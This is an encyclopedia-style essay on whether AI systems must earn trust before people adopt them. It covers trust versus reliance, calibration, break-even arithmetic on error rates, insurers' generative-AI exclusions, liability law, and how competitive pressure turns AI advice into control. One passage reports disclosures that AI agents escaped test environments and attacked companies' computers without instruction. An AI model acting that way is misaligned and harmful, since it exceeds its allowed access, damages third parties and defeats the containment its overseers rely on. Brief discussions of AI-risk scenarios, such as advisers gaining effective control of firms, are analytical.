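# Must AI systems earn trust before people adopt them?

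## Trust, reliance and adoption

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the expectation that an AI system will do what a person needs when something is at stake. Many people and firms adopt an AI system because it is useful, and look for reasons to trust it later or never. Still, many of the psychologists, engineers and philosophers who study trust in AI regard it as a condition for the technology's spread. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) begin their survey of 1,156 articles, *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, by noting the widespread belief that trust is critical to systems "that people will use and safely rely upon".

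In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Simon Willison, a software engineer with 25 years of experience, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and testing programs. He had stopped reading every line it wrote, even for software in live use, and felt guilty about it. Unlike a team of human programmers, Claude Code has no reputation to lose and can't answer for its mistakes. He also couldn't judge the quality of software "from looking at it", because an agent can now produce in half an hour the tests and documentation that used to be a sign of long care. He kept using Claude Code anyway. He distrusted it only partly, because it kept getting straightforward jobs right, but using AI despite distrusting it is common among programmers. Stack Overflow's *developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) reports that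 their use of AI rose from 76% to 84% while their trust in it fell from 40% to 29%.

### What the words mean

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Much of the research since then has used this definition. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis relies on the program, even if she does not trust it.

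When Lee and See wrote, the most popular definition of trust was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some authors defined it as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See instead used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. They separated the two because workload and self-confidence also affect whether an operator switches a machine on, and a researcher who calls that action "trust" cannot distinguish these influences. The distinction matters even more for adoption, because if trust meant willingness to rely, everyone who willingly adopts a system would trust it by definition, and no survey could show otherwise.

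A system's trustworthiness is the degree to which it deserves people's expectations of it. Engineers can improve trustworthiness, but Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust cannot be programmed, because people infer it from what they see, often from limited cues. The inference can be wrong in either direction. Peters and Visser (2023) observe in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that people often trust an untrustworthy model, and that some people will not trust even the most trustworthy one.

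Trust is earned when it rests on evidence of how the system performs in the use at hand. Lee and See list three kinds of information that people rely on: what the automation has done so far, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. A record of performance is the most straightforward way to earn trust. Knowing how a system works can help people apply that record to new cases, but faith in the designers' intentions does not earn trust by itself. The record can come from other people's use. Willison would rather have a program that somebody has used daily for two weeks than one with immaculate documentation, though that first user had to start without a record.

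Adoption means taking a system into regular use, and the adopter may be a person, a firm or a public body. A firm can adopt a tool that its employees then don't rely on, and their reason may not be distrust. *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a Gallup poll that asked American workers why they didn't use their employer's AI tools. The most common answer was that they preferred to keep working as they do now.

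### Calibration

Lee and See wanted people's trust to match what the automation can do, a match known as calibration. People who overtrust a system tend to rely on it where it fails. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People who distrust a capable system tend not to use it, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

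*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of appropriate trust to work on decision aids in the 1980s and 1990s, and finds that researchers still have no agreed definition of it. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke compared a system's reliability with how far people relied on it, while Lee and Moray compared its capability with how far people trusted it. Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped people to judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so an intervention can correct people's view of a system without much changing how they use it. It is safer to use two separate terms, calibration for the match between trust and performance, and over-reliance for acting on a system where it is wrong or where its reliability does not justify it.

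A user can also judge a system correctly on average but wrongly in a particular case. Lee and See therefore added specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. Elizabeth Bloch, a Louisiana employment lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times, uses ChatGPT to make heated letters more diplomatic but finds AI prone to making things up in legal research. Asking her only whether she trusts AI would not capture this difference. Specificity over time is harder to achieve because the capabilities of AI tools keep changing; Stack Overflow compares them to a kitchen knife whose weight and sharpness vary.

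People who trust automation readily can be better at catching its failures. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, where the automation's reliability was constant, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

### Reliance without trust

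Since trust and reliance are separate, they can combine in four ways. The table's two examples of trust come from Lee and See, and its two examples of distrust come from AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

| | Relied on | Not relied on |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The crew of the *Royal Majesty* leave the ship's course to an automated navigation system. | Operators trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. |
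| **Not trusted** | A third of Americans who recently used AI for health information distrust its accuracy. | Tamara Ruppart, who has a family history of breast cancer, finds chatbots too risky for health advice and asks doctors in her husband's family. |

The health users are a somewhat imperfect example of reliance despite low trust, because people can ask a chatbot a question without following its answer. Everett and colleagues report a better example from a cross-cultural study of moral advice. Participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but AI and human advice changed their judgements by about the same amount.

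People can rely on an AI system they do not trust if they check its output before acting on it. A programmer in the online discussion *Do you trust AI dev tools?* argues that "trust isn't needed" if developers review code from an AI as they would any other code. But the same programmer calls the days spent with Claude Code exhausting, because there is so much to read. Checking can replace trust only as long as somebody is willing to do it.

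Other people use AI without ever quite deciding to rely on it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) write that few people would trust a food or an investment that nobody fully understood, that nobody was accountable for, and that people used without knowing it. Yet they point out that generative AI is already in search engines, shops and social media. They recommend "hopeful skepticism" towards it rather than trust.

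### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would object to the table's upper row altogether. Much of their argument goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper. *Trust and Antitrust* argues that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they had depended on his routine and not on any kindness towards them. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust," and describes a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, counting on the security guards and the owner's wish for profit.

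On this view, an AI system is like Kant's routine. It has no good will towards its users and makes no commitments to them, so people can rely on it and be disappointed by it, but they cannot trust it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Mark Ryan have argued that AI is something to rely on rather than trust. Some critics add that talk of trusting AI is dangerous as well as mistaken. Willison's unease about Claude Code is similar, because he missed having someone to hold to account.

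Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Everett and colleagues accept that this evidence about how people think and speak does not refute the philosophical point.

The question about adoption remains under either answer. Even if Bryson and Ryan are right, a hospital considering a diagnostic program must still form some expectation of how often the program will be correct, and decide whether to gather evidence for that expectation before or after it starts using the program. Calling the expectation "confidence" would not change this. Calling it "trust" in Lee and See's sense, an attitude about whether a goal will be met, does not imply that the machine has good will.

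For Baier, reasonable trust between people requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. This standard falls short of proof, and people rely on it when they fall asleep on trains among strangers. But they can do so because they know what strangers are generally like, and they have no such familiarity with the class of things a new AI system belongs to.

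### Fact, duty and permission

Whether AI systems must earn trust before people adopt them can be divided into three questions. Does trust in fact come before adoption? Should it? When is it reasonable for someone to adopt a system that has not yet earned trust?

Writers on the subject often fail to separate these questions. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, which Everett and colleagues quote, call trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI. If this is a prediction, it means that people will shun systems that do not deserve their trust, and usage records could refute it. If it is a demand, it means that nobody should use such systems, and widespread use would be a reason for alarm rather than a refutation. The third question is separate because a general duty to wait for evidence might allow exceptions where little can go wrong, or where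 the person who takes the risk also bears the loss. Willison, for example, is happy for people to build personal tools from code they have never read, since a bug hurts only them, but he calls the same practice "grossly irresponsible" in software for others.

### A rule for when reliance pays

A little arithmetic makes the third question more definite. Suppose a firm can hand a routine task to an AI system. A task done right saves the firm an amount V, a task done wrong costs it L, and not using the system gives zero. If the system gets a share p of the tasks wrong, the average result per task is

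(1 − p) × V − p × L.

A firm gains on average from using an AI system when the error rate p is below V/(V + L), where V is the gain from a correct task and L is the loss from an error. With V = $20 and L = $400, the limit is 20/420, or about 4.8%. At that rate, one error in 21 tasks cancels the gain from the other 20. At an error rate of 4% the firm makes an average of $3.20 a task, and at 6% it loses $5.20.

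Trust enters the formula through the firm's estimate of the error rate, p. The estimate affects the decision only by being above or below the limit. A manager who estimates 1% when the true rate is 4% still makes the right decision, while one who estimates 4% when it is 6% is closer to the truth but loses money. The formula also shows how someone can reasonably rely on a system she distrusts. A user who expects one wrong result in every 30 may say she does not trust the system, but at these prices she still gains an average of $6 per task. For Bloch, the lawyer, the consequences of an error depend on the use. A clumsy phrase in a draft letter takes a moment to edit, while a false citation can bring a sanction from a judge, so the same error rate could be tolerable for letters and ruinous for citations.

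The rule uses averages and leaves out the cost of checking, but its greater weakness in practice is that the user usually does not know p. A developer's published error rates come from its own tests, and the firm's tasks may be harder or different. Carson and colleagues note that the systems do not indicate which answers are wrong, which leaves verification to users. A firm that does not verify the answers cannot count its errors. Early experience is also less informative than it seems. A system that gets one task in ten wrong will still complete its first ten tasks without a mistake about 35% of the time, and a firm that kept using it because of those results would lose an average of $22 on every later task.

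## The view that systems people do not trust will not be adopted

People who hold this view expect distrust to stop adoption, at least where mistakes are expensive. A start-up co-founder argued this in 2016, in an online discussion of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year. The co-founder was replying to Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, who expected companies to hand more and more control to AI systems because their competitors would. Sotala argued that an AI manager could think faster than people, take in more information and stay out of office politics.

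The co-founder, whose company had raised more than $75 million, thought this naive. Investors and executives are terrified of additional risk because they suffer the largest losses when something goes wrong. Every AI system makes errors, and a new one will probably make more than an experienced person. If an AI strategist backs the wrong product, the company loses hundreds of millions of dollars and discovers the mistake only after the product has flopped. Shareholders hold the directors personally accountable, and the insurer refuses to pay because the managers deliberately took themselves out of the decision. Managers can foresee this, so they will let AI advise them but won't let it make the decisions.

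The co-founder allowed two exceptions. The first was narrow work that somebody has already broken down into simple steps. A restaurant can buy a machine that flips burgers and go back to paying a person if the machine fails. The second was work where someone else bears the cost of a mistake. The co-founder argued that Uber could want self-driving cars because the car's owner would pay for an accident. In both cases, the firm's own loss from an error (L in the previous section's rule) is small. The co-founder's argument is therefore mostly about who pays for errors, and it relies on distrust only in the sense that managers can't rule out a large loss.

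Sotala answered that human strategists make enormous mistakes too, and that trading firms already let software risk huge sums. He also asked whether insurers would call it irresponsible to start an AI system on a junior employee's duties, under supervision, and expand them later. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) went on to accept that the risk of a malfunction may hold back large, established companies, but he thought their caution would give start-ups a reason to try autonomous AI, as a way of overtaking them. This is a good reply, because a start-up with little capital can't lose more than it has, which limits its L, and once it succeeds, its cautious rivals have to reconsider. The co-founder had watched people with a great deal to lose, and their caution may be better evidence about who adopts last than about whether anyone adopts.

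### Trust as a route to uptake

Governments have arrived at a similar view. The European Commission's 2020 white paper, which followed its 2019 ethics guidelines, named lack of trust as a main reason for slow uptake, along with a lack of investment and skills. The reasoning is that regulation makes AI systems trustworthy, and people notice this, come to trust the systems, and then use them. If this is right, strict rules help the AI industry by increasing the use of its systems.

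Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, wrote that meeting technical requirements "won't ensure widespread adoption" of an AI system, because the user decides whether to trust it. They thought this decision depends on the user's general readiness to trust AI, which differs even between people who see a system the same way, and on how trustworthy the system seems for the task. The user judges that trustworthiness by what the system is like to use, which technical qualities matter for the task, and whether the system seems to have enough of them. For example, a patient and a music listener would weigh accuracy differently. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023.

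Stanton and Jensen also wrote that reliance on voice assistants implies that people deem them trustworthy to some degree. Counting reliance as trust would make the policy claim true by definition. Someone may let an assistant keep her shopping list only because a forgotten item would do little harm. Stack Overflow measured trust and use separately and found that programmers' use of AI rose while their trust fell, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the claim. The finding is consistent with a weaker version, in which programmers would have adopted AI even faster if they had trusted it.

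### Where errors are costly

A commercial form of the argument is common among people who work on AI safety. In 2023, some of them urged AI companies to invest in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, arguing that a company that fails to solve it will be unable to sell its most powerful systems. On this view, no government would let a company release an AI system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as no regulator would approve a drug with that risk. Even without a risk of catastrophe, businesses would not use a model widely if its developer couldn't ensure that it obeyed the law. Journalists, employees, boards and security officials would press the company to hold back even if customers could not detect the danger themselves.

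Events since then have partly tested this prediction. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked companies' computers without instruction. The same article describes AI as increasingly embedded in business operations. Evidence of unsafe behaviour did not, by itself, stop businesses from adopting AI, though these incidents were far smaller than the disasters the argument concerns.

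Better evidence for the view comes from fields where individual errors do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in these fields and will continue to do so. They had collected about 50 uses of machine learning that inform decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. They think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate in testing everything that might go wrong in use.

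One example is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the variables in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Caution also slows development. Developers needed more than two decades to improve self-driving cars because each round of driving on real roads could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

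It isn't clear how much of this delay is due to distrust. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce many of the limits, so a hospital manager who fully trusts a new device may still have to wait for approval. Old statistical models may also remain in use because they are cheap and easy to explain in court. The Epic case is partly evidence against the view, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone had shown that it worked there.

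Narayanan expects a delay rather than the refusal the co-founder predicted. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, he and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, discuss a future in which chief executives leave every important decision to AI because their competitors do. Narayanan thinks the world is heading there, but over decades. In the meantime, he expects AI agents to succeed or fail depending on how much harm their errors do. He found a research agent that writes reports more useful than one that shops, because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase. Cotra asked whether he would think differently if, by 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want it. He agreed that this would be "a big shift".

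Cotra objected that the two of them were asking different questions. The most conservative users, in medicine or law, determine when AI has spread everywhere, but the least conservative determine when it first has large effects. Neither regulation nor customers' preferences restrain people who use it illegitimately. Her point also applies to the co-founder's argument, for the same reason that Sotala's point about start-ups does.

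### What insurers did

The co-founder's prediction about insurers is the easiest part of the argument to check, because insurers have to file their policy wording with US state regulators. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for the American market, published forms that let an insurer exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone, damages property or defames a competitor. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest version removes all three kinds of cover where the harm arises out of generative AI. One narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and another applies to products and finished work.

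Insurers were quick to file AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted no state filings in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Every state but Minnesota had at least one. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April. The count doesn't support that title, because a filing allows an insurer to attach an exclusion to its policies but doesn't show that it has. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention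 AI in September.

The co-founder was broadly right that insurers would be reluctant to pay, but the reason was different. The imagined insurer refused because managers had removed themselves from the decision, whereas the broadest ISO form applies whether or not they did. If a builder uses AI for one cost estimate and does everything else by hand, the exclusion could still apply to a later claim on that job. Some insurers write their own definitions, and according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big "I", an association of insurance agents, these may distinguish a chatbot that gives information from an agent that acts. If courts and insurers settle on that distinction, insurance will favour AI that advises, as the co-founder expected. At present, a firm can lose its cover even if it keeps AI in an advisory role.

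Insurers worry most about many losses at once. AI Central quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not easily absorb thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. Liability insurers normally assume that one customer's accident is unrelated to another's, and that assumption fails when the customers all use models from the same few developers.

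Some insurance cover for AI remains, however. Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many AI losses still fall under existing policies. For example, directors' and officers' insurance may cover claims that arise when a hiring tool discriminates or a company exaggerates what its AI can do. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects exclusions to reach those policies too, which would bring directors closer to the position the co-founder described. Specialist insurers such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now sell separate AI cover, according to *用AI闖禍不賠了？* from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Trades Coverage found no such product for contractors among state-licensed insurers. Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of Chubb, expects a mixture of exclusions and separate AI policies, with certification standards to help insurers tell careful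 users from careless ones. He says in Hemenway's *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (2026) that insurers have not yet taken AI into account when pricing liability.

Greenberg's remark matters for adoption because insurers that did not price AI were subsidising systems that were not worth using. The firm from the previous section loses an average of $5.20 a task at an error rate of 6%. Suppose its ordinary liability policy, which never mentions AI, pays $300 of the $400 that each error costs. The firm's own loss per error, L, falls to $100, its break-even error rate rises from 4.8% to 16.7%, and it makes an average of $12.80 a task. An insurer that knew the error rate would charge at least $18 a task for this cover, and the firm would again lose at least $5.20. Insurance was therefore having the opposite effect from the one the co-founder assumed, and the new exclusions remove the subsidy.

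### Who pays for the errors

Courts have so far been unwilling to let companies blame their AI systems for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Larger sums are at stake when AI harms third parties. AI Central describes how Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for more than $110 million after an AI summary in its search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says that customers cancelled contracts and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024.

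In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, manufacturers must compensate people harmed by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A court can presume the defect if the technology is so complex that the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving it. This narrows the co-founder's second exception, because a maker of AI systems will find it harder to leave a car's owner or a passer-by with the costs of an accident.

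But the directive protects private individuals, and it covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A company that loses money because its AI system chose a bad product or mispriced an order can't claim under it. The company must rely on its contract with the supplier and whatever insurance it has left. So when AI makes the kind of decision the co-founder had in mind, most of the loss still falls on the firm using the system, and if the argument is right, such firms will be careful.

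### Whether firms held back

Few managers who adopt AI seem to have been careful about insurance, and exclusions can discourage only those who know about them. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, writes that most of brokers' clients have not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost cover anyway. Lawyers give a similar account. National Law Review's *Client Alert* describes businesses that adopt AI on the assumption that insurance will help if something goes wrong. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing cover separately in several kinds of policy, often by changing a definition, so a customer may see no obvious exclusion and still have no policy that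 covers the whole risk. All of these people sell advice or services to companies worried about such risks, but their accounts agree, and they describe firms that adopted AI without checking their cover.

Contractors are the closest thing to a test case, because their standard policies are among those most affected by the exclusions. A survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, which Rosanes also cites, found that 38% of contractors reported a measurable effect of AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. They used it most for estimating costs and managing bids. There is no sign that contractors are retreating from AI, but the survey can't show how fast use would have grown if insurers had kept covering it, and many contractors may have answered before their policies came up for renewal.

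It may be too early to tell. Saini reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" on an earnings call in October 2026. The managers in the co-founder's story are afraid because they have seen what happens to people who lose a company's money. But few managers have yet seen an insurer refuse a large AI claim, and a few well-known refusals could change their behaviour faster than thousands of filings.

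### Systems that only appear reliable

If firms did hold back from systems they distrust, developers would have a reason to make systems that buyers trust, which is not quite the same as making systems that deserve trust. Critics of the commercial argument in AI safety made this objection in 2023. They agreed that companies would fix failures that embarrass them in public, such as the outbursts of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, but doubted that companies would put the same effort into faults that buyers can't see. They also feared that a company that had fixed everything its customers complained about would believe its system was safe. Stanton and Jensen's account of trust supports the objection, because it holds that users respond to how trustworthy a system seems. It has also become easier to make a system seem trustworthy, as Willison found with tests and documentation.

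The usual reply is that repeated use corrects false impressions. A buyer can be wrong about a system on the first day, but a firm that uses it every week will see the errors, stop paying and warn others. This is convincing when errors are frequent and obvious. If a system gets one task in ten wrong, a firm has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tasks without an error. The reply is less convincing when the differences in error rates are smaller. In the worked example, a system is profitable at an error rate of 4% but not at 6%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a manager has to check about 700 tasks.

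Rare disasters, the kind of loss that frightened the co-founder's executives, are the hardest for a single firm to learn about from its own experience. Suppose that an error costs $400,000 instead of $400 and happens once in 10,000 tasks. The average loss from errors is then $40 a task, twice the gain from a correct one, so the firm should not use the system. Yet the system has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 tasks without an error. The firm would then have made $20,000, and its managers would have good reason to think that the system had earned their trust.

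An insurer could estimate this risk even though a single firm can't. With 1,000 such firms as customers, each of which had completed 1,000 tasks, it would expect about 100 of these errors, enough to work out what to charge for covering them. But it learns about errors from claims, and once it excludes AI from its policies, it has much less reason to collect that information.

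## The view that useful systems are adopted before they are trusted

On 18 June 2020, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) questioned the European Commission's claim that lack of trust slows the uptake of AI. In its assessment, *White Paper on AI of the European Commission*, BDI asked the Commission to examine whether lack of trust was really a main obstacle. Its reasoning, quoted in *Bridging the AI Trust Gap* (Baudoin and Pummill, 2021), was that people say they worry about privacy but give their data away for small conveniences, a mismatch that researchers call the privacy paradox. BDI saw the same mismatch in AI, and thought that "even a minimal additional benefit or cost saving" could be enough for consumers to use less trustworthy systems.

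Baudoin and Pummill discount the argument because BDI was trying to head off new laws. But the argument strengthens the case for regulation, because if a small saving can win customers for a less trustworthy product, the market won't punish its maker. Other German figures fit BDI's doubt. Inside Telecom's *EU Hates to Say That Zero Trust AI Is Here* reports a 2025 survey in which 66% of Germans used AI and 32% had confidence in its output. AIDAQ's *Breakthrough in artificial intelligence* lists legal uncertainty and a lack of technical know-how as the biggest obstacles for companies, at 53% each.

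BDI described what people do but gave few reasons for it. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala listed reasons why people who had built an AI with general intelligence might deliberately let it act on its own, or even put it in charge of a corporation: economic benefit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical or philosophical convictions, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperate circumstances. Only confidence in the AI's safety requires trust. The economic reasons also apply to much simpler systems, and they work in several ways.

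### Early gains and late losses

An adopter often sees what a system saves long before seeing what it costs. The firm in the worked example gains $20 from a correct task and loses $400 from an error. With a system that has an error rate of 10%, its expected gain is $18 a task and its expected loss is $40, so it loses an average of $22. Suppose the firm hands over ten tasks a week, and errors take three months to surface because a wrong clause in a contract does no harm until somebody disputes it. After 13 weeks, the firm has handed over 130 tasks, counted $2,600 in savings and received no complaints. By then the system has made about 13 errors, which will cost the firm about $5,200.

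The firm could get this far without trusting the system, just by trying it and finding that it seemed profitable. The record so far doesn't include any losses that haven't had time to appear.

The delay can be much longer. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace points out that in many scenarios where AI endangers humanity, the disaster comes decades after the decisions that led to it. People commonly care much less about future strangers than about themselves now, so they may go ahead even if they foresee the harm. Delay explains little where errors show up within seconds, as when a programmer's code won't run.

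### Losses that fall on other people

Grace's main argument is that a person who refuses a system she distrusts pays the full price of refusing but barely reduces the harm to society. Grace imagines a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that people are gradually losing control of the world by handing resources to such systems. She cares about this, but her hiring the AI would add very little to the problem, and hiring a human instead would cost her another $9,900. So she hires a system that she distrusts and thinks society would be better off without.

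In Grace's other example, a person has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project. The person thinks there is a 1% chance that this model threatens humanity's existence, and values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, the expected loss from deployment is therefore less than a tenth of a career. Calling off the project would hurt their prospects more than that, so they deploy the model. Grace's point is that someone with fairly ordinary values could make this choice, even though many people would find it appalling.

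The same reasoning applies to the firm with the 10% error rate. If it bears only a share s of each loss, its average result per task is

$18 − s × $40,

and using the system pays when s is below 0.45. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss makes $8 a task, while its customers or other people lose $30. The firm may know the error rate exactly and have no illusions about the system. The co-founder who argued with Sotala treated cases like this as exceptions. How exceptional they are depends on liability law, and on whether the people who suffer the harm can trace it to the firm.

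A manager with a conscience might count the whole $40 and refuse. Grace argues that even this restraint weakens when people expect others to go ahead anyway. Suppose the manager thinks there is an 80% chance that, if her firm refuses the work, a rival will do it with the same system. Refusing then spares outsiders an expected $6 rather than $30. Subtracting that $6 and the firm's own $10 from the $18 gain leaves $2 in favour of using the system. If every manager in the industry reasons like this, outsiders lose the full $30 on every task.

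Some shared losses are harder to notice than a faulty contract. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI assistance can gradually weaken people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In the model, private users and society get the same immediate benefit, but private users give less weight to the lost ability, so they adopt more AI than is best for society. Moderate use can still leave both better off.

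### Pressure from rivals

Now suppose that the firm bears the whole loss, but that staying out costs it K in lost business for every task. Using the system loses the firm an average of $22 a task, so it loses less by adopting when K is above $22. If K is $30, adopting leaves it $8 a task better off, though it still loses money. The two conditions can also combine. If staying out costs $10 a task, any firm that bears less than 70% of the loss is better off adopting.

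Sotala's desperate users are an extreme case of the same condition. Someone close to death loses almost everything by staying out, so they can reasonably try a system that will probably fail. K can also grow after adoption. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over functions to AI systems until so much depends on them that people keep them running despite knowing the risk. Once a firm has dismissed its clerks and rebuilt its work around a system, leaving would cost it far more than never starting would have.

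It is less obvious why K should be so high. A rival with the same system and the same share of the losses also loses $22 a task, so it can't undercut anybody for long unless its errors take months to surface or other people pay for them. Customers who want an answer the same day might also take all their business to the rival, in which case one lost task costs far more than the $20 the system would have saved on it. Competition explains the spread of an unprofitable system better than it explains the first adoption, because staying out costs nothing before any rival adopts, and a firm that adopts alone must win more than $22 a task in new business to come out ahead.

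Once every firm has adopted AI, none has an advantage over the others. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models this among trading institutions and calls it a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. Institutions gain nothing from using AI, but any that gave it up would lose, partly because its managers fear for their careers and partly because human processes are slower. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm hopes to take market share by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel when they all do it. Better AI makes this worse because each firm then hopes to gain more.

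Employees can face similar pressure from one another. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models workers who face a penalty, such as lower wages or a worse ranking, if their output falls below the average. In equilibrium they all produce the same amount, so nobody is penalized, but the threat of the penalty still leads them to use more AI than would be best for them as a group.

### From advice to control

The co-founder expected managers to take advice from AI but make the decisions themselves. Sotala doubted that this arrangement would last. He described an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In his 2016 essay, he cited a remark by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, that modern bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame for the result. Sotala thought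 following an AI system's recommendations would protect them even better.

This effect could be strong. Suppose a manager expects ten times as much blame for wrongly overruling the adviser as for wrongly following it. To protect herself, she should follow its advice unless she is more than 91% sure it is wrong. If both mistakes cost the firm the same amount, the firm would want her to overrule the adviser whenever she thought it more likely wrong than right. Once an adviser has a good reputation, fear of blame can therefore stop people from departing from its advice, although the co-founder thought the same fear would keep AI out of important decisions.

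Sotala's adviser has earned some trust through its record, but people may extend that trust to decisions the record doesn't cover. In another of his scenarios, Google lets an AI adviser guide its product launches and strategy, becomes more powerful as a result, and then takes increasingly questionable actions on the adviser's advice. Success with product launches would be little evidence that those later actions were wise.

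In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, gives other reasons why people will stop deciding for themselves. Gwern was responding to the proposal that AI should only give information and leave all actions to humans. The first reason is speed. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the number of decisions, and a competitor that drops the check escapes this limit. The limit is crippling in high-speed trading, which is why Gwern found Knight Capital's huge software loss in 2012 unsurprising. The limit matters less in a law firm, where few clients would leave over a five-minute delay.

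Another reason is that people who mostly approve an AI system's choices lose the skill to correct them, much as drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the skill to find their own way, and eventually introduce more errors than they remove. Advice is also often a poor substitute for what the user wants. A person who asks for directions, for example, would usually rather get there without having to drive. Gwern also argues that systems that act can become more intelligent than systems that only advise, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a problem.

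Gwern's examples support the argument to different degrees. Advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, looks like a case of earned trust. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players left most of the play to the computer and chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. Every game has a clear result, so players could learn that their interventions were losing games before they stopped intervening.

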